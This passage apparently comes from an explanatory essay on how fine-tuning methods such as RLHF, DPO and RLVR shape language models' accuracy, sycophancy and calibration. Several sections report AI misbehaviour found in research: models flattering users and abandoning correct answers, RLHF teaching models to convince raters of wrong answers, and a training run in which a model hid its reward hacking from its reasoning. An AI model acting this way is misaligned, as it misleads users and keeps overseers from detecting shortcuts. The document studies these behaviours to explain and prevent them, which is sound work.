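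People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback, for 65%. In a separate test with a smaller model, better and more varied examples helped, but adding more of the same kind did not. Loss on held-out text was a poor guide to answer quality, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final version of LIMA by hand.

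People's preferences are a poor measure of ability, however, because a well-presented answer can be wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's less than 1% of the time.

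Accuracy also kept rising with more data, roughly as a power of the number of examples, in tests on mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that require several facts. In mathematics and multi-fact questions, most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall up to the full training sets of 7,500 and 2,700 examples respectively. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

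Lambert agrees that a few examples can greatly change a model's style, and that base models contain abilities that later training brings out. A new round of fine-tuning raised the average test score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48, with most of its pretraining unchanged. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because today's reward-based training can teach long reasoning and uses a growing share of the computing power.

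Some of this disagreement is about words, because fine-tuning could mostly draw on existing abilities and still change the model thoroughly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues against picturing a neutral base model under a removable layer of politeness and refusals, because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge. If accuracy rises with more examples, the examples could be teaching new abilities or making existing ones more reliable.

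### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replaces "superficial" with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score:

C(T at δ) = the smallest length of P such that P scores at least δ on T

The conditional complexity, C(T at δ | θ), is the same quantity when the program can use a model whose parameters, θ, don't count towards the program's length. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can use a good language model might need only a few lines and a prompt. On this definition, the hypothesis is that pretrained models make many complex tasks simple.

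No procedure can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and recorded the length and score of each, which shows how much information is enough but not how little would do. They used three methods, each based on an earlier argument for the hypothesis:

| What the program contains | How it uses the model | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
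| A compressed prompt with a few examples | Puts the prompt before each question and leaves the parameters alone | The shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then has it answer | Medium lengths |
| A set of trained extra parameters | Adds them to the model | The longest programs |

The model itself compresses the text, and each passage takes up about as many bits as the model's loss on it, so examples the model already predicts well add little to the program's length.

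The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The main tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as writing only in lowercase. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a typical image file, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on this.

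Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can score well even if the best possible score requires far more information, so performance can keep rising with more data without refuting the hypothesis.

They then compared untrained, pretrained and fully trained versions of the two smaller models. The best GSM8K score they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching the pretrained model's best scores took about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, it took about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough for strong performance, and the best scores were also higher. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

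These results support the view that pretraining supplies most of what these tasks require, and that later training makes it much easier to use. The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably exaggerates the contrast. It is about the size of SmolLM3, so a program of that length can contain a new value for every parameter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate their largest training set at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. If the training run could be repeated exactly, a much shorter program could reach the same score by storing those examples and retraining the model.

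The comparison also does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained versions appear to date from before mid-training, and Olmo 3's post-training included reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models were trained on GSM8K and IFEval material during post-training, which could partly explain why such short programs were enough. To separate out this effect, they added tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

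*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a different measure, meant to distinguish teaching a new ability from bringing out an old one. It adds up the model's loss on each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the finished model's loss on the same number of new answers. If the losses on 100 training answers total 300 bits and the finished model's loss is 2 bits on each new answer, training has absorbed 100 bits of information that helps with new cases. Random answers give a result near zero, because memorizing them does not help with new ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method of storing training examples counts the full size of the examples, including details that do not help with new cases.

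Neither measure shows what training selected for. A few bits could be enough to make a model answer like an exam key instead of like a character in a novel who lies, or the reverse. Either change would have a large effect on whether its answers are true.

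## Fine-tuning by reward

Supervised fine-tuning needs an example answer for every prompt, but judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training needs only a number rating each one, called the reward.

### From comparisons to a number

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgements. People grade answers inconsistently when they see them one at a time, because one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Developers therefore usually show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with the last step replaced.

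The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects the rewards r(A) and r(B) to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 should win 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

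The reward model's loss on each pair is −log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. This is the pretraining loss with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary, and the lowest loss again comes from matching the frequencies. If raters prefer a flattering mistake to a plain correct answer 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the mistake 1 point higher, whether the raters liked the tone, missed the error or never checked.

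### Raising the reward without drifting too far

The developer then trains the language model to earn higher rewards. If the model writes answer y with probability q(y), the average reward rises fastest in this direction:

∇(average reward) = Σ q(y) × r(y) × ∇ log q(y)

Reinforcement learning scores a whole answer, whatever its wording, so "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Canberra" can both earn the full reward. This is the main change from the earlier stages, which score how well the model predicts a given text. In Wu and colleagues' version for supervised fine-tuning, only one exact wording earned a reward.

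A single score for a whole answer doesn't distinguish its good parts from its bad ones, so training usually also strengthens any wrong step in a well-rewarded answer. The formula also lacks Wu and colleagues' division by q(y), so an answer that the model rarely writes has little influence. In practice, the training program estimates the sum from a handful of sampled answers, and an answer outside the sample contributes nothing.

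Maximizing the reward alone tends to go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. Some very different text might get a high score by accident, and training would then make it common. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model, whose probabilities are q₀(y). The quantity to maximize becomes

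Σ q(y) r(y) − β × D(q‖q₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for pretraining, here with natural logarithms, and β sets how much drifting costs. The best possible model has a simple formula:

q*(y) = q₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This distribution, q*, maximizes the quantity above, which can be rewritten as β ln Z − β × D(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise.

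Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion and asks the model whether that opinion is right. The model might give a true answer, a false answer that agrees with the user, or an irrelevant one. The raters like the answer that agrees with the user best.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability at β = 5 | At β = 1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
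| False but agreeable | 0.30 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63, 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. They add up to 3.95, so the agreeable falsehood's probability is 2.22/3.95, or 0.56. The true answer loses probability because its reward of 1, though positive, is below the starting model's average of 1.2. The falsehood is more likely than the true answer when β is below about 1.44.

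If the raters had noticed the error and the two rewards had been swapped, the true answer would have risen to 0.83 at β = 1. In both cases the formula makes answers more common in proportion to a score, so any connection with the truth has to come from the score.

### Two variants: DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimization, the method behind Olmo 3's preference training, does without a separate reward model. Its inventors turned the formula for q* around to find which rewards would make a given model the best possible one:

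r(y) = β ln(q(y)/q₀(y)) + β ln Z

Any language model therefore implies a set of rewards, which depend on how much more probable each answer is than it was at the start. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so the awkward term β ln Z, which would require a sum over all possible answers, cancels out. That leaves a loss that a program can compute directly from a pair in which A is the better answer and B the worse:

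loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β × [ln(q(A)/q₀(A)) − ln(q(B)/q₀(B))]

In the example, with β = 1, the agreeable answer's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and the true answer's fell from 0.60 to 0.41. The logarithms of these new-to-old ratios differ by 1, which matches the raters' 73% preference for the agreeable answer. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can decrease even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model does not write new answers during training.

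RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic form, in which training raises the total probability of all the answers the program would mark right, including those that use a method found in none of the model's examples. Supervised fine-tuning can't reward such answers.

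### What the reward depends on

For each kind of reward, one can apply the counterfactual test by asking whether an answer would have scored lower if it had been false:

| Kind of reward | What the score depends on | A false answer that still scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which answer a rater prefers, or a reward model's prediction of this | A mistake that the rater finds convincing |
| Written rule | Whether a judge model thinks the answer follows the rule | A mistake that the judge model shares |
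| Groundedness | Whether a supplied source supports the answer | An old opening time copied from an outdated leaflet |
| Checker's verdict | Whether the result matches a reference or passes tests | A program that fails only on cases the tests leave out |

A written rule can mention truth explicitly. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic introduced a "constitution" for its models in 2022, a list of principles in plain language that included one about whether an answer is truthful. The model used the list to criticize and revise its own answers and to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices served as preference data. But a rule about truth cannot supply knowledge that the model judging the answers lacks. If that model has learned that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it will favour answers that repeat the myth.

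Groundedness is easier to check than truth, since the judge only has to compare the answer with a document. But rewarding groundedness also penalizes true statements that the document does not contain, so it suits a system that summarizes contracts better than one that answers general questions.

An automatic checker's score is the reward that tracks truth most closely, but only where a program can determine whether an answer is correct. On math problems with a good answer key, training selects for correct results. The checker may give 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", in which case guessing never lowers the score.

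Of the reward signals, approval applies to the widest range of questions but is the least closely tied to truth. Developers knew this early on. Lambert points out that Anthropic's main 2022 RLHF paper described training for helpfulness and harmlessness but did not focus on honesty, because the researchers expected other techniques to work better for that than human feedback alone.

### When approval and truth come apart

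Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by giving up a correct answer when a user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues linked it to the preference data. Raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, as in the worked example.

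In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when training exploits raters' mistakes. People with limited time judged answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

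The problem reached ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that it had tuned partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert notes that OpenAI had not caught the problem in its internal tests or its trials with users. Trials that measure whether users like a model would probably miss it, since they measure much the same thing as the reward.

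Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that RLHF is at most part of the explanation for sycophancy, although these cases suggest that RLHF creates it. They tested 741 saved versions from 30 open model lineages, each running from early pretraining to the released model. Each test began with a short story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so that every version started from the same answers. The user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave its verdict again.

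Weak models often change their verdicts for no reason. Near the end of the main pretraining phase, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed 46% of its verdicts after the neutral remark alone. Huang and Cai therefore measured how much more often a model changed its verdict when the user disagreed than after the neutral remark.

For this model, the extra share was 24 percentage points before mid-training. It rose to 59 points within 2,000 updates when instruction-style text entered the training data, long before training used any rater's preferences or rewards. Later training lowered it in the "Instruct" version and raised it in the "Think" version, each time by about 15 points or less. In the Swiss model Apertus, the share was low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across the 29 lineages in which Huang and Cai could compare the base model with the released one, the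 share typically changed by 11 points, with no common direction.

In the formula, an agreeable answer can be common because its reward is high or because it was already probable before fine-tuning. Ordinary text includes conversations in which people defer to each other and example dialogues with an obliging assistant, and a model can learn to yield from either without being rewarded for it. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that preference data can reward agreement, but it counts against treating sycophancy as a product of RLHF alone.

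Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yields on. Two models built on the same Llama base reacted very differently to the story about the peanuts. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes 3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's own version rose only from 49% to 60%. Most models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO already showed most of the released model's pattern after DPO, and later reinforcement learning changed little. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which had only reinforcement learning after the base stage, often kept much of the base model's pattern.

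Huang and Cai could not separate the effects of the data, the training method and the length of training, because these usually changed together. Their measure also counts every change of verdict, including corrections of wrong ones. In this experiment, a model that always yields to the user would correct planted mistakes as readily as it abandons right answers. It would still be unreliable, because its answer would depend on what the user said.

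### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Developers can also discourage behavior with a negative reward, and the counterfactual test applies to these penalties too. They often penalize reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut they did not intend. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem.

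Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased as much as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

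A solution that used a shortcut was more likely to be penalized if the model mentioned the shortcut in its reasoning. Leaving out the mention could avoid the penalty, so training selected for silence about shortcuts, although the developers had wanted to select against the shortcuts themselves. Early in the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of the shortcuts it used, so using a shortcut and mentioning it went together, as smallness and blackness do in Sober's toy.

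Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence about why the hacking itself increased, since the ordinary reward for passing tests could explain that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run with the penalty as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers rely on that reasoning to find shortcuts, and a penalty makes the shortcuts harder to find.

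### New abilities or sharper old ones

RLVR plainly makes right answers more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that were out of its reach before. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

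A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Many researchers treat pass@k at large k as a measure of what the model can do at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions, allowing up to 256 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already had the ability. This view is now known as sharpening, because the idea is that RLVR only concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find.

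Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0 on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Even if the sharpening view is right, RLVR still selects for correct answers. Natural selection does not create the traits it favours either. Some insects had to be resistant to DDT before the poison could make resistance common.

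When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some researchers replying to Yue and colleagues therefore assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that reach more favourable conclusions about RLVR this way, and others in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems models could solve. It argues that choosing training problems according to how the model does over many attempts can also extend that range.

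Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what this means. In RLVR a model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds even once, p is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions, which can reduce the variety needed to solve other problems. Average pass@256 could therefore fall despite real gains.

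They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

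This is good evidence that the falling average does not prove RLVR teaches nothing. But the base model may have been able to solve the newly solved problems too. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

The tilting formula allows for large changes in such cases. With β = 0.05 and a reward that is higher by 1, the odds of an answer grow by a factor of exp(20), or nearly half a billion, so even a one-in-a-million solution could become the usual one. But training can't strengthen a right answer until one is sampled, and if right answers come up once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing one. Whether RLVR extends a model's range may therefore depend largely on the choice of problems and the length of training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey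 of reasoning models, reaches a similar view and adds that many apparent conflicts between studies reflect how well the base model already suited the task.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which changes in behaviour produce the gain, using a 4-billion-parameter base model that scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems and 19.3% after RLVR. They first tried literal sharpening, sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of the base model's probabilities. This would turn an 80/20 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" into 99.6/0.4. Sharpening raised the score on an easier mathematics test from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the 84.4% that RLVR reached, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems.

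Literal sharpening raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which favours answers that were already likely, including wrong ones. RLVR instead multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on whether the checker accepts the answer, so it can favour an unlikely answer over a likely one. The failure of literal sharpening shows that the base model's probabilities are not enough to pick out the right solutions, but it does not refute Yue and colleagues, whose claim was about which solutions the base model can reach at all.

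Next, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain. Using the base model's own top choice at the later points of disagreement added only a little, so most of the remaining gain depended on using the trained model's choices there.

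The phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle slightly understates the trained model's contribution. The answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Still, the base model could evidently do nearly all of the working once something else had steered it. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require the trained model's loss of range.

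*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) supports the sharpening view with results from a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Over 13 saved versions, the model's first-attempt score on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta also inserted arithmetic errors into the model's working and trained probes to detect them from its internal states. The probes did about equally well on every version, so this part of training did not noticeably improve the model's internal record of its errors.

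In this case pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta take the high starting figure as proof that the knowledge was already there. But their earliest version had already been through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and 200 steps of RLVR, so the figure cannot show whether the base model had that knowledge.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives a more specific idea of what improves. Dalton took three successive versions of an Olmo 3 model, saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and had them add numbers of up to six digits. Probes could recover the carried digits about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after RLVR. Dalton then gave each version reasoning that another had written and asked for the final answer. Given the same reasoning,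 all three did about equally well, and all three did better with reasoning from the RLVR version. On this task, RLVR had improved the reasoning that the model wrote, while the earlier versions could already use good reasoning when given it.

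## How fine-tuning changes confidence, guessing and variety in answers

A more accurate model can still be hard to rely on if people can't tell which of its answers to trust. Pretraining tends to give a model probabilities that match how often it is right, but fine-tuning often weakens that match.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each. It is calibrated on those questions if 70 answers are correct, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are.

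Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is 70% confident about everything and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The paper also distinguishes three signs of confidence: token probabilities, a figure the model states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can disagree; for example, a model with well-calibrated token probabilities may still say that it is 95% sure of nearly everything.

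Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For example, a model might give 60 answers with 90% confidence and get 75% of them right, and give 40 answers with 60% confidence and get 55% of them right. Its expected calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

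### Why pretraining favours calibrated answers

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, which the pretraining loss scores directly. Confidence is harder to measure on an open question, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore had models answer each question 50 times, drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", its confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer.

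Base models get this number right, which is surprising because pretraining never scores it. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower the probability of every wording in the largest group until they total 60%, and raise the probabilities of the other answers to make up the difference. This would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question on average. If gradient descent finds simple, general improvements like this one, a pretrained model should have few left to make.

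Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume the rest, that training finds these adjustments, with only partial theoretical support. This assumption is most plausible when the adjustment is easy to learn. To make "Paris" answers less likely, a model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any of the answer. It must therefore be able to estimate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

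They derived three predictions and tested them in over 650 experiments, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Prediction | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base models that answer directly are calibrated | Their training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, and they can anticipate their answers | Nearly all were, including models with under a billion parameters |
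| Preference training and reinforcement learning can break calibration | These methods do not minimize that loss | Many fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Reasoning step by step can break calibration | A model cannot anticipate an answer that it has yet to work out | Base models became underconfident in mathematics |

The second row includes a comparison of different kinds of fine-tuning on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was much worse. The theory predicts this difference because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, while DPO replaces it.

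The underconfidence in the third row comes partly from measuring confidence by counting answers. When a base model works through a school mathematics problem 50 times, its most common answer is almost always right but often appears in far fewer than 50 of the attempts. To test the proposed explanation for calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of several base models to predict the model's own spread of answers directly from the question. Where this was easy to learn, the model was also well calibrated.

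Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and on similar questions they are correct 60% and 40% of the time. If it draws answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours giving the likelier answer every time, which a test like Nakkiran and colleagues' would measure as 100% confidence with 60% accuracy. The cross-entropy loss rules this out, because a model that gives the other answer a probability of 0 has an infinite loss whenever that answer comes next.

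### Calibrated to what people write

An answer is correct in these tests if it matches a reference answer, while in pretraining the correct continuation is whatever text comes next in the document. The two mostly agree on trivia, because people who write about it are mostly right.

Where people are commonly mistaken, a model can be well calibrated as a predictor of text but poorly calibrated about the facts. In the example of the Great Wall myth, the best-scoring model repeats the myth in 70% of its answers, as often as the corpus does. That rate is perfectly calibrated as a prediction about text, but it amounts to 70% confidence in a false claim about the wall. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions and answers are not a typical sample of the training text. Good calibration on trivia is weak evidence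 that pretraining selects for truth, since a model that only matched what people write would do equally well there.

The measured confidence can also depend on the question's wording, so some of what looks like doubt about a fact is sensitivity to phrasing. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, note that a model may give quite different spreads of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and to a paraphrase of it. They found that dividing a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases gave a better indication of which answers were correct.

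### Higher accuracy, worse calibration

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the probability of each option served as the model's confidence in it. They tested the fine-tuned versions both with and without the chat layout that marks the turns of a conversation. These are averages over the six models:

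| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned, without the chat layout | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned, with the chat layout | 72.9% | 0.22 |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. With the chat layout, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. Because the fine-tuned versions had been through several kinds of training, the comparison can't show which kind raised the error.

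The fine-tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the confidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining, so at least part of the overconfidence comes from whose turn the answer is in rather than from what the model has learned about the question.

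Reinforcement learning does not always make calibration worse. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Averaged over four sets of questions, the calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.17 to 0.19 for the Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.21 for the Mistral model, and staying at 0.26 for the Qwen model. They then added a second reward, which was higher for correct answers that agreed with the model's other answers to the same question and for wrong answers that disagreed with them. The error fell to between 0.11 and 0.13, and accuracy stayed broadly similar to that of the models trained for correctness alone. The first reward gives a wrong answer 0 however often the model repeats it, but the second is lower for repeated mistakes, so agreement becomes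 a better sign of being right.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to the largest commercial models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Errors that a flawless corpus would not prevent

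Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, in July, June and January, though his birthday is in autumn.

False sentences in the corpus are one source of such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make them even if every sentence were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A model that predicts such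 text well has to give about 20% of its probability to statements about these people, but it can only guess their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are false for each person. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. It should make few such errors about countries' capitals, because each capital appears in the corpus many times.

The birthday result follows from a more general one, which compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take an equal mixture of true statements and random falsehoods, and use the language model to sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. If it sorts a share m of them wrongly, then

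error rate when writing ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the corpus. When V/E and δ are close to zero, a model that missorts 10% of the mixture must write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

A model can escape this limit by making δ large. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or repeat only sentences it has read, and never state a falsehood. But it would then predict new text poorly, so pretraining does not produce such a model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already suggested that fine-tuning reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*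 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), says that a well-aligned model "should be poorly calibrated".

"Calibrated" here means matching the training corpus, so the term isn't praise for overconfidence. People who write about someone's birthday usually state the date, so a model that admits it doesn't know obscure birthdays is poorly calibrated in this sense. The same model could still be right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.

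### Grading that rewards guessing

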